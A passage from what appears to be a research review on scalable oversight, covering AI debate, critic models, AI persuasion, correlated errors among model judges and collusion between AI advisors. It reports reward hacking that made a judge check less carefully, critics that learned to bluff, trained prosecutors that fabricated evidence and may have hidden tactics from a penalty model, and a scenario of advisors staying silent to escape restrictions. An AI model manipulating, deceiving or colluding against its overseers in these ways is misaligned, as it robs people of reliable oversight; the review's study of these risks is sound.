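In each debate, two debaters defended opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge who couldn't see the source material picked a winner. The debaters stood in for the AI that needs oversight, and the judge stood in for the overseer. The gap is therefore between the advisors and the judge, not between an advising AI and a weaker opponent.

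Engels and colleagues first ran debates with many combinations of debater and judge, and used the results to rate each model in each role. They then compared these ratings with a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and fitted a line to the relationship. In their full model, the line is flat for models too weak to debate or judge at all, rises as general ability starts to help, and becomes flat again once more ability makes no difference. They left out the flat parts when the data did not show them.

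More capable models were better judges on three of the four sets of questions, and capability made little difference on the fourth. More capable debaters were not harder to judge. Engels and colleagues expected this because debaters argue against each other. When the same model argues both sides, a more capable model is better at both defending a false answer and attacking it. A weaker opponent would remove that balance, so the result doesn't apply to an overseer whose only critic is a much weaker trusted model.

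They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often nested scalable oversight would succeed. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still, and so on up to the AI that people want to use. Every step has to succeed, so if there are two steps and each succeeds 72% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 52% of the time.

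For debate, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% when the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. This is much higher than in the other games they studied, but barely above the 50% that a judge would achieve by choosing at random in a single debate. As the gap widens further, the estimate falls towards 50%.

The estimate is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models in these debates were 274 points apart, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 83% of the time. Beyond that gap, the estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The debates used only 20 questions from each set, and the models date from early 2025 or earlier. The direction of the result is more believable than the exact number.

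### Whether more rounds help

In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the judge gained as much from the critic's opening statement alone as from a full debate with rebuttals. In the three successful pairings, it reached the same verdict either way in 94% to 99% of cases. Asking the advisors to continue would therefore not have helped an overseer who found the debate hard to follow.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that a rebuttal can matter when the judge is weaker than the model it judges. They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model learns to give answers that another model, the judge, rates highly. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to get higher ratings without doing the task any better. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems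 and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge.

When the solver argued alone, it learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its ratings kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge didn't change during training, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver had learned to write answers that made the judge check less carefully, which is closer to manipulation than an ordinary mistake is.

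Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which earned a reward whenever the judge rejected the solver's answer. They instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward taught these critics to object anyway, so in practice they became assigned opponents. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it with the correct answers. Accuracy then held up instead of falling, which matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

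The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, a critique was better than none, and adding a rebuttal from the solver was better still. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a single critique. In early tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal didn't help, as Elasky and colleagues also found. A rebuttal may be most useful to a judge that can't tell on its own whether the critic's objection is sound.

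But the weaker judge was still easily swayed. The critics relied heavily on bluffing and emphasis instead of the mathematics, and the solvers did the same. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critiques, because otherwise the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. They think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The limits have a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

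In another test, they trained a critic to say whether an answer was correct, and it learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. A second advisor may therefore correctly identify a bad proposal and still fail to convince the overseer.

### An opponent weaker than the advising AI

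All of these critics were as capable as the AI they criticised, because the same model played both roles. Kenton and colleagues briefly mention a preliminary result that comes closest to testing an outmatched opponent. They used existing models as critics without training them alongside the solver. The critics stayed the same as the solver improved, and the results were no better than with no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic together with the solver is essential. They give no figures and don't say how capable these critics were, so the result is only suggestive. But a weaker trusted model is in a similar position, because developers trust it as it is and leave it unchanged while the advising AI keeps improving.

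Elasky and colleagues' findings are somewhat more hopeful. In their experiment, the critic's usefulness depended on whether it was better than the judge, not on whether it could match the proposer. Suppose an AI proposes changes to a hospital's drug-ordering system, and the manager who approves them can't read code. An older model that can read code might be much better than she is at spotting a faulty change, even if it is far less capable than the AI. If she were an experienced programmer, the older model might not help.

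A model that is worse than the overseer overall might still help if it notices different problems. Suppose 30 of the AI's proposals are harmful, and the manager spots 15 of them alone while the older model spots 12. If 10 of those 12 are among her 15, the model can point out only two that she missed. If she missed all 12, together they could catch 27. Elasky and colleagues compared overall scores, so by their first condition the model would not help in either case. An organisation should therefore test which harmful proposals a critic catches, as well as how many.

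The second advisor's task also matters. Elasky and colleagues tried giving the judge a second model that argued for its own answer instead of criticising the proposer's. This made no significant difference with the larger Qwen models and lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points with the smaller ones. An overseer may therefore gain more by asking a trusted model to look for faults in the AI's proposal than by asking it for its own plan. An independent plan is still useful as a baseline for measuring the AI's influence.

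A critic can also miss a mistake by checking the wrong thing. In a trial with olympiad mathematics, a proposer decided that a puzzle about sharing candies among 25 students required adding the numbers from 0 to 24, and answered 300. The critic checked the addition, which was correct, and endorsed the answer. But the answer was wrong, apparently because the proposer had misunderstood the question. A weaker critic is probably even more likely to accept the advising AI's interpretation of the problem and check only the calculation.

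A critic weaker than the advising AI also has to defend its objection against the AI's reply. The rebuttals in these experiments came from a model no more capable than the critic, so the experiments don't show what happens when a much stronger AI answers a weak critic who is right. Rebuttals added nothing for judges who could check the critic's claims themselves, so a capable overseer could reasonably decide after reading a single critique, without letting the advising AI reply. A less capable overseer may need the rebuttal to recognise a bad objection, but a persuasive AI could also use it to convince her to reject a good one.

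### How many manipulated approvals would survive

The earlier calculations showed that an overseer's continued agreement is useful evidence only if manipulated approvals survive an opponent's objections less often than freely given ones. None of these experiments measured those survival rates, but they show how similar the two rates could be.

The most favourable case is the larger Qwen pairing of Elasky and colleagues. If the judge would have approved 70% of the wrong answers without a critic, a fall of 35 points leaves about half of those approvals, while nearly all approvals of right answers remain. If one approval in five was manipulated to begin with, and manipulated approvals behaved like approvals of wrong answers, the manipulated share would fall from 20% to about 11%. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic didn't reduce the approval of wrong answers at all, so the share would stay at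 20%. The critic was as capable as the proposer in both cases, and there is little reason to expect a weaker one to do better.

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing beliefs that someone else had planted. They instructed some of their model judges to hold a false general belief, like those that many of the human participants held, and then showed them a debate on a related question. Among these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with its accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2%. Because about four in five of its wrong answers remained, and judges with a true belief gave up hardly any right answers, the same calculation lowers the chance of manipulation only from 20% to about 17%.

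GPT-5.2 had gained significantly from debate without such instructions, but when it started with a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. It kept at least nine in ten of its wrong answers, so its continued agreement would be almost worthless as evidence. A judge that handles debates well under normal conditions may do badly once someone has shaped its view of the subject, and an overseer of a manipulative AI would be in that position.

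Instructing a model differs from deceiving it, however. The judges had instructions to answer from an assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so a judge that stuck to a false answer may only have been following instructions. The instructions also stayed in place throughout the debate, whereas an overseer may be able to spend an afternoon away from the advising AI to think.

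Errors by models are only a rough proxy for the manipulation of people. As in the experiments with people, most of the wrong answers that Elasky and colleagues' judges approved were honest mistakes. A manipulative AI could choose arguments whose flaws the opponent is unlikely to find, which would raise the survival rate.

People and models also differ in what persuades them. Debates by the same model made people more accurate and Gemma much less accurate, so a survival rate measured with one kind of judge could be far too high or too low for another. A model judge usually starts each case afresh, whereas a human overseer may feel indebted to the advising AI, worry about looking foolish for reversing a decision, or remember years of good advice. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, and that a gap between people and a much more capable AI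 may lead to different kinds of failure.

In their training results, the solver became better at winning over a judge that stayed the same. So if developers keep training an advising AI on its overseers' approvals, a survival rate that they measured in January may be too low by June, even if the overseers and the opponent haven't changed.

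## Persuasion studies and exposure to the other side

Debate experiments count right answers, while persuasion studies measure how far a conversation moves someone's opinion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, whether or not the question has a right answer. Shifts in opinion are closer to what worries an overseer's organisation, because an AI that can reliably move the overseer towards approval could do so whether the proposal is good or bad.

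In the ideal experiment, one AI would change people's opinions, a second AI would then argue against it, and researchers would measure how much of the first AI's effect remained. A search of recent preprints found no randomised study like this. In debate experiments, people hear two opposing AIs, but no AI has tried to change their opinions beforehand. In persuasion studies, each person usually meets a single persuader. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) either talked to one model or read one message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared one chatbot with a video of a person stating their position and with a video on an unrelated topic. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) added a second AI to some conversations, but as another listener for the persuader to convince, not as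 an opponent.

### How far an AI can outargue a human opponent

An organisation might ask a person to argue against its advising AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how unevenly matched the two could be. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or a leading AI model, and the researchers didn't tell people which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

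| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control | How much further the AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

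The fourth experiment measured an action, which is closer to an approval. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for it. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so a debater who spent one reply on each would need nearly an hour.

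Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap in two ways. First, they gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. The debaters then made more claims, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive. In an analysis that pooled the two experiments, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. Second, the researchers made the AI write replies about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

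An organisation could put the same limit on its advising AI, much as Irving and colleagues proposed short statements for debate. But the limit would also restrict an honest AI, and some proposals need more than 50 words of explanation at a time. A weaker trusted model may be a better match for the advising AI than a person in this one respect, since it can write as quickly even if it understands less.

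The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). An overseer therefore has little reason to trust her feeling that both advisors are being honest with her.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A waiting period before an irreversible approval might help, though this follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect disappears in a day or a week. Waiting also won't help much if the overseer keeps talking to the AI every day during that period.

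### When opposing arguments meet

Nobody in these experiments heard both sides, so adding these figures gives only a guess at the result of a joint hearing. If the effects do add up, an overseer whom the AI moves about 13 points towards approval and an elite debater moves about 8 points back would end up roughly 5 points closer to approval than she began. With an ordinary colleague as the opponent, she would end up about 8 points closer.

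In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied what happens when people hear both sides of an issue. They gave people competing frames, which are arguments that emphasise one consideration over others. One topic was a proposal to limit a city's growth. A supporter might emphasise that it would protect open land, and an opponent that it would make housing more expensive. Chong and Druckman had other people rate the frames beforehand, so they knew which ones were strong.

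When people heard equally strong frames from opposing sides, the frames largely cancelled out, and opinions ended up close to those of people who had heard neither. When people heard a weak frame and an opposing strong one, their opinions moved towards the strong one. Some weak frames seemed to push people further towards the strong side than if they had heard the strong frame alone. Repeating a weak frame did little to make it more persuasive.

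These results support the earlier worry that a weak opponent may backfire, and they also show that a strong one can do only so much. A frame counted as "strong" if people found it convincing, whether or not it was true. Two equally convincing advisors may return an overseer to her original opinion, which is useful if the aim is to remove the AI's influence but not if that opinion was wrong. The experiments used short written arguments by people, not conversations with an AI that can adapt to each listener.

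### When an AI argues against a settled belief

An alternative advisor may arrive long after the advising AI has shaped what the overseer believes. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a rough parallel, in which an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they already believed. The AI in that study corresponds to the alternative advisor, and the beliefs it challenged came from elsewhere.

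Participants described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, with an average above 80. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI about the theory lowered confidence by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for a conversation about an unrelated subject. A single message from the AI responding to the person's own reasons lowered confidence about four fifths as much as a full conversation. An alternative advisor may therefore be able to have most of its effect through a written note.

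Before the conversation, people also rated how much they agreed that they had heard many arguments against their belief and had discussed it with people who disagreed. Beliefs shifted about as much among people who recalled more of this exposure as among those who recalled less. The best estimate is that the AI's effect was 1.4 points smaller for people one standard deviation above the average in recalled exposure than for people one standard deviation below it. The 95% interval runs from about 7 points smaller to about 4 points larger, so a moderate difference is still possible.

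This is encouraging for an organisation whose overseer has already dismissed some objections, because a good new one may still persuade her. But Costello and colleagues relied on people's memories of hearing counterarguments instead of assigning people to hear them, and people who seek out disagreement may differ in other ways from people who avoid it. The earlier counterarguments also supported the AI's side. The result therefore doesn't show whether hearing an opponent first would protect someone from an AI that later argued for something false.

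The weaker people remembered the earlier counterarguments as being, the less they moved, by about 3.5 points per standard deviation. Hearing a weak opponent may make people less receptive to a better one, but it's just as likely that stubborn people call every opposing argument weak. The result may also be chance, since it was one of about a dozen such comparisons.

Most people kept their belief despite this large effect. Among those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 17% ended below it in the first experiment and 23% in the second. If manipulated approvals were as durable, about 77% to 83% of them would survive a capable opponent speaking alone. If 20% of approvals are manipulated, and 77% of those survive along with 95% of free ones, then by the earlier formula about 17% of the surviving approvals would be manipulated, down only slightly from 20%. A belief held for years is probably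 harder to shift than an approval given yesterday, but it may be comparable to the approval of an overseer who has long relied on the same AI.

Costello and colleagues also tested what made the AI persuasive by changing one feature at a time. The only change that clearly mattered was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, which reduced the fall in confidence from 10.9 points to 3.8. Halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference, which seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that speed was important. But the shorter replies only cut the number of factual claims per conversation from 26 to about 18, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' limits cut it from 37 to 12.

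If people are persuaded mainly by evidence, factual objections from an opposing advisor should help distinguish unsound approvals from sound ones. However, the AI in this study was arguing against conspiracy theories and had plenty of accurate evidence to use. An advisor assigned to oppose a sound proposal has much less, and may try to persuade by other means.

### Attacking the advisor instead of the advice

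One way for an opposing advisor to win is to persuade the overseer that the advising AI is biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how well this works on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control increases the amount of affordable housing. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, had three rounds of conversation to persuade each person of the economists' view.

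Beforehand, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. Others also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party and read about his donations or public statements. One group read only that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts, and a control group read nothing.

In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the partisan warning and by 0.86 with the version that included the photograph, which is 28% less than in the control group (95% interval 16% to 40%). The general warning had no detectable effect. A standard notice that "this AI may be biased" would probably have equally little effect on an overseer.

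None of the warnings mentioned rent control or immigration. By the standard of most economists, the AI was right, so the warnings helped people keep mistaken views. The material about Altman was accurate in both versions. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about his $200,000 donation to help re-elect Joe Biden. An opponent can evidently make the same advisor look hostile to almost anyone by choosing which true facts to mention.

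So a fall in approvals may not show that an opponent has undone manipulation. In the control group, 34% of people gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who received the strongest warning. If the same figures held for overseers who began by doubting a sound proposal, the advising AI would win over 34% of them by itself and 22% when an opponent called the AI biased. The opponent would have cut approvals by 12 percentage points without finding anything wrong with the proposal. To separate the effects of the two kinds of criticism, experimenters could have one group hear an opponent that discusses only the proposal and another hear one that discusses only the AI.

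Doubts about a source are sometimes good evidence, especially when an overseer can't check what it tells her. If the company that built the AI earns more whenever she approves, she should know that. The warned participants also kept engaging. They wrote more and argued back harder, though in defence of the belief they had arrived with. The warnings slightly lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general, so an AI opponent may lose some credibility by giving them.

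Costello and colleagues found no detectable difference when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, or when they presented the conversation as a debate. The two studies are compatible, because Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only a reduction of more than half and could easily have missed one of 28%. Being on the other political side is also a more serious charge than wanting to persuade. An engineer who hears that an AI is biased towards deferring inspections may react less strongly than a voter who hears that it favours the other party. The engineer would also usually hear the warning after the AI had made its case, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read the warnings first.

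### Training an opponent to win

To make an assigned opponent more effective, developers might train it with a reward for changing an overseer's mind. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) shows what a model can learn from such a reward. The study used records of criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model acted as prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and had three turns to persuade another model, acting as juror, to convict. After each turn, the juror gave its probability of conviction. Almost all of the prosecutor's reward came from the rise in that probability.

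The smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised jurors that began at 10% by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Training also made the prosecutors much less honest. Fabricated claims, meaning evidence that wasn't on the list, rose more than fourfold. In the case of a man accused of murdering someone during a ghost scare, a prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which the evidence didn't establish. Prosecutors also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed jurors to change their minds.

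Training against jurors that began at 10% produced more fabrication than training against jurors that began at 50%. This is a bad sign for an assigned opponent, which usually argues to an overseer who has just approved something and is hard to persuade otherwise.

The prosecutors weren't always knowingly lying. When Wei and colleagues asked them whether their invented claims were true, the trained models wrongly accepted more of them than the untrained models did. The trained models also made more mistakes when asked during an argument than outside one. So an overseer can't rely on asking the opponent whether it is sure.

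Honest methods such as logical argument also went with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did nothing to favour them over dishonest ones. Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Describing acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the instructions | Slightly fewer bad tactics at first, but they returned during training |
| Also training on examples of clean arguments first | A larger improvement at first, most of which training wore away |
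| Training the prosecutor to recognise fabrications | Nearly perfect recognition, but about as many bad tactics as before |
| Instructions plus a penalty for each bad tactic | 55% to 57% fewer bad tactics |
| Instructions, clean examples from a stronger model and penalties | 61% to 72% fewer bad tactics |

The prosecutors' reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a tactic was off limits just before they used it. Penalties worked better because they changed what the prosecutors gained by cheating. But the penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, and they made the prosecutors less persuasive. An organisation may therefore have to accept an opponent that is more honest but overturns fewer manipulated approvals. The model that imposed the penalties also seems to have counted the bad tactics afterwards, so part of the improvement could come from prosecutors learning to hide those tactics.

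No defence lawyer took part, and the juror was a model. In theory, a capable opponent would expose fabrications and so remove the incentive to fabricate. An opponent may not be enough in practice, since Kenton and colleagues' critics learned to bluff even though the solvers could reply. Kurvers and colleagues' advisor gained influence over people by contradicting a rival that was honest throughout.

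Penalties also depend on having something to check claims against. Wei and colleagues could count fabrications because each trial came with a complete list of evidence. A water utility could similarly have a separate model compare every claim from both advisors with its maintenance records before the engineer reads it. If the dispute is about what an untested system will do next year, no such list exists, and a checker may not be able to tell an invented risk from a real one.

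## Shared errors, conformity and collusion between advisors

An alternative advisor's agreement is evidence for a proposal only to the extent that the advisor would have objected to a bad one. It may fail to object to a bad proposal because it makes the same mistake as the advising AI, because the advising AI has persuaded it, or because it is deliberately withholding its objection. These cases look the same to the overseer, since both advisors recommend approval in each.

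### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose a payments company tests two AI advisors on 1,000 software changes that it knows to be harmful, and each advisor misses 100 of them (10%). If their mistakes are independent, the second advisor misses 10% of the changes that the first misses, so 10 changes (1%) get past both. If the advisors tend to make the same mistakes, the second might miss 60% of what the first misses, so 60 changes (6%) get past both. Each advisor still misses 10% on its own, but the second now catches only 40 of the 100 changes that the first misses, instead of 90. These numbers are invented, but measurements of recent models come close to them.

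Simply counting how often two models agree would exaggerate their similarity, because good models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. A measure called error consistency allows for this:

(observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

The payments company's advisors with similar blind spots both catch the harmful change in 86% of cases and both miss it in 6%, so they match on 92%. They would match on 82% if their errors were independent, so their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Independent models would score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together would score 1.

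*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure into one called CAPA, which treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, so a model that prefers A by 51% to 49% counts as similar to one that prefers B by the same margin.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to hard questions, without an answer key. After allowing for the models' accuracy, they still found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge, for example, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A trusted model that resembles the advising AI may therefore judge it too generously,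 even without any intention to deceive.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern by a different measure, how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

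Kim and colleagues' measure matters most when advisors give figures or explanations, because an overseer who hears the same wrong figure from two advisors will probably take it as confirmation. When advisors can only answer "approve" or "refuse", two mistaken advisors always agree, so the important number is how often both are mistaken.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of much newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, the same as for the payments company's invented advisors. At that correlation, when one model is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.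 The estimate is imprecise because the models made few mistakes (the 95% interval for the correlation is 0.42 to 0.68). On 300 pairs from a dataset for safety training, the correlation was 0.60, and the three models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single model.

More advisors help less than one might expect when their errors are correlated. If *n* advisors have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

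*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Two advisors with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.3. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent models would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

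Choosing an advisor from another developer does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's experiment, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer made models only 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to give the same wrong answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.65 among small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities, with no clear difference between families, so using small models doesn't guarantee independence either.

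A person may be a more independent advisor than another AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Similar models or hard questions?

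Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, challenge the 2025 findings. Two models can both get a hard question wrong without sharing a source of error. When Jo and colleagues accounted for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement in the data Kim and colleagues had used disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, a question that all of them got wrong looked hard, and the models seemed unrelated. When they added models from other developers that got such questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is correct. Later evidence suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the similarity. Hossain and colleagues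 measured difficulty by the mistakes of a separate group of weaker models, and allowing for it left the correlation among the most capable models almost unchanged on one dataset and slightly lower on the other.

The overseer is equally exposed whether the models share a blind spot or the flaw is hard for any model to find, because either way it gets past both advisors. If the models share a blind spot, a differently trained one may catch the flaw, but if the flaw is hard for any model to find, the company may need a human specialist or a trial run of the software.

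Hiding the source of a proposal is unlikely to help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, and each model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the models who wrote each answer reduced this preference by about 8%, so they evidently favoured their own work even without being told which answers were theirs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that in research on this bias, a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Comparing several judges' views of the same answer avoids this problem.

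### When the advising AI wins over the other advisor

An alternative advisor that starts with a sound objection may later give it up. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* shows how an audience can respond when this happens. In Japan, 480 people talked with an AI that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and voiced doubts at first. In two groups, Yuu announced in the third of five rounds that it was convinced, and in another it stayed doubtful to the end. Some participants had chatted with Yuu about everyday habits beforehand.

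Participants rated their eating habits on a five-point scale before the conversation and their intentions on a similar scale afterwards. The table compares each group's average rise with that of people who talked to the persuader alone. The paper gives the first difference directly, and the other two follow from its published comparisons.

| Yuu's behaviour | Rise compared with persuader alone |
|---|---|
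| Chatted first, stayed doubtful | 0.36 points smaller |
| Chatted first, then gave in | 0.27 points larger |
| Gave in without chatting first | 0.16 points smaller |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a companion who gives in makes a persuader more effective than it would be alone. It does show that a doubtful companion offers people some protection, which they lose if it gives in. Among people who had chatted with Yuu, the rise was 0.63 points larger when it gave in than when it held out, a significant difference. Participants' self-reported acceptance also rose sharply in the round when Yuu changed its mind.

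The finding suggests a risk in letting a weaker trusted model argue with the advising AI in front of the overseer, though the experiment dealt with healthy eating, a mild subject, and nobody in it had to approve anything. Earlier studies of whether people conform to machines also gave mixed results. If the trusted model gives in, the overseer loses an objector and sees an advisor she trusts endorse the proposal. A friendly working relationship with that model could make its agreement more persuasive to her. An advising AI that can't persuade her directly could focus on the weaker model, which may be easier to persuade. One small model in Carro and colleagues' experiment did no better than guessing after it read a debate.

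The weaker model is sometimes right to give in to the advising AI, which may have supplied a fact the model lacked. If the model has recorded its own assessment first, as Babichenko's results suggest it should, the company can show the overseer that assessment, any later change and the reason for the change. If the reason is a fact about the software, someone can check it. The company should also measure whether the model gives in less often on proposals known to be harmful than on good ones. An assigned opponent avoids the problem of giving in because it never endorses a proposal.

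### Why advisors might keep quiet on purpose

Advisors collude when they coordinate to keep something from the overseer, and they can do this without wanting the same thing. Suppose the advising AI wants its software changes approved, while the alternative advisor, which also helps to plan the budget, wants more computing power. Each will sometimes have something to hide that the other could expose, so both may gain if they routinely stay silent. Each may also cover for the other because it expects the company to restrict all its AIs if it catches one of them lying. They might not need to exchange messages, because one advisor can stay silent once and see whether the other does the same in return.

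As a made-up example, suppose the alternative advisor gains 1 point by exposing the advising AI now. If it stays silent, it instead gains 0.2 points each later time the advising AI keeps quiet for it in return. Silence then earns it more points only if it expects more than five such occasions, which is a reason not to pair the same two advisors for years.

Developers could discourage collusion by giving the advisors opposed rewards. If the opponent gains exactly what the advising AI loses, no bargain can benefit both. An assigned opponent has this advantage over a neutral advisor, but only if the AIs' actual goals are opposed, and those goals may differ from what their developers rewarded. Two AIs with opposed rewards in each debate may still both want to avoid restrictions. Rewards for exposing a rival also encourage false accusations, much as Wei and colleagues' prosecutors learned to invent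 evidence.

Using advisors from separate developers or with separate training makes exposure more likely because a conspiracy fails if any member breaks it. Suppose each of five advisors has a 70% chance of going along with a deception. If their choices are independent, all five stay silent only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If they are copies that always choose alike, all five stay silent 70% of the time. A company that sells one of the models also has a commercial reason to want it to expose a competitor's model. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so their inclinations to collude may not be independent either.

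Opposed rewards and separate training should make collusion harder, but these are only arguments about incentives. The company could test for collusion using proposals it knows are harmful. It would show each one to the alternative advisor alone, then with the advising AI's argument, and then while the two AIs can exchange messages. If the advisor misses the harm when alone, it lacks the ability to spot it or shares the advising AI's blind spot. If it drops its objection after reading the argument, the advising AI has probably persuaded it. If it stops objecting only when the two can communicate, collusion becomes a serious possibility. However, an advisor that recognised the test could behave well throughout.

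### Independence at the cost of ability

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the advisors whose errors were most independent were the least accurate. Errors by five small models that anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.07 with errors by the most capable models. But the small models chose the better response 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, while the six most capable models averaged 89%.

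These averages let us estimate what each kind of model would add as a second judge. A capable model makes about 110 mistakes in 1,000 decisions.

| Second judge | Mistakes it catches, out of 110 | Right decisions it disputes, out of 890 | Share of its objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another capable model | 55 | 55 | 50% |
| A small model | 62 | 292 | 18% |

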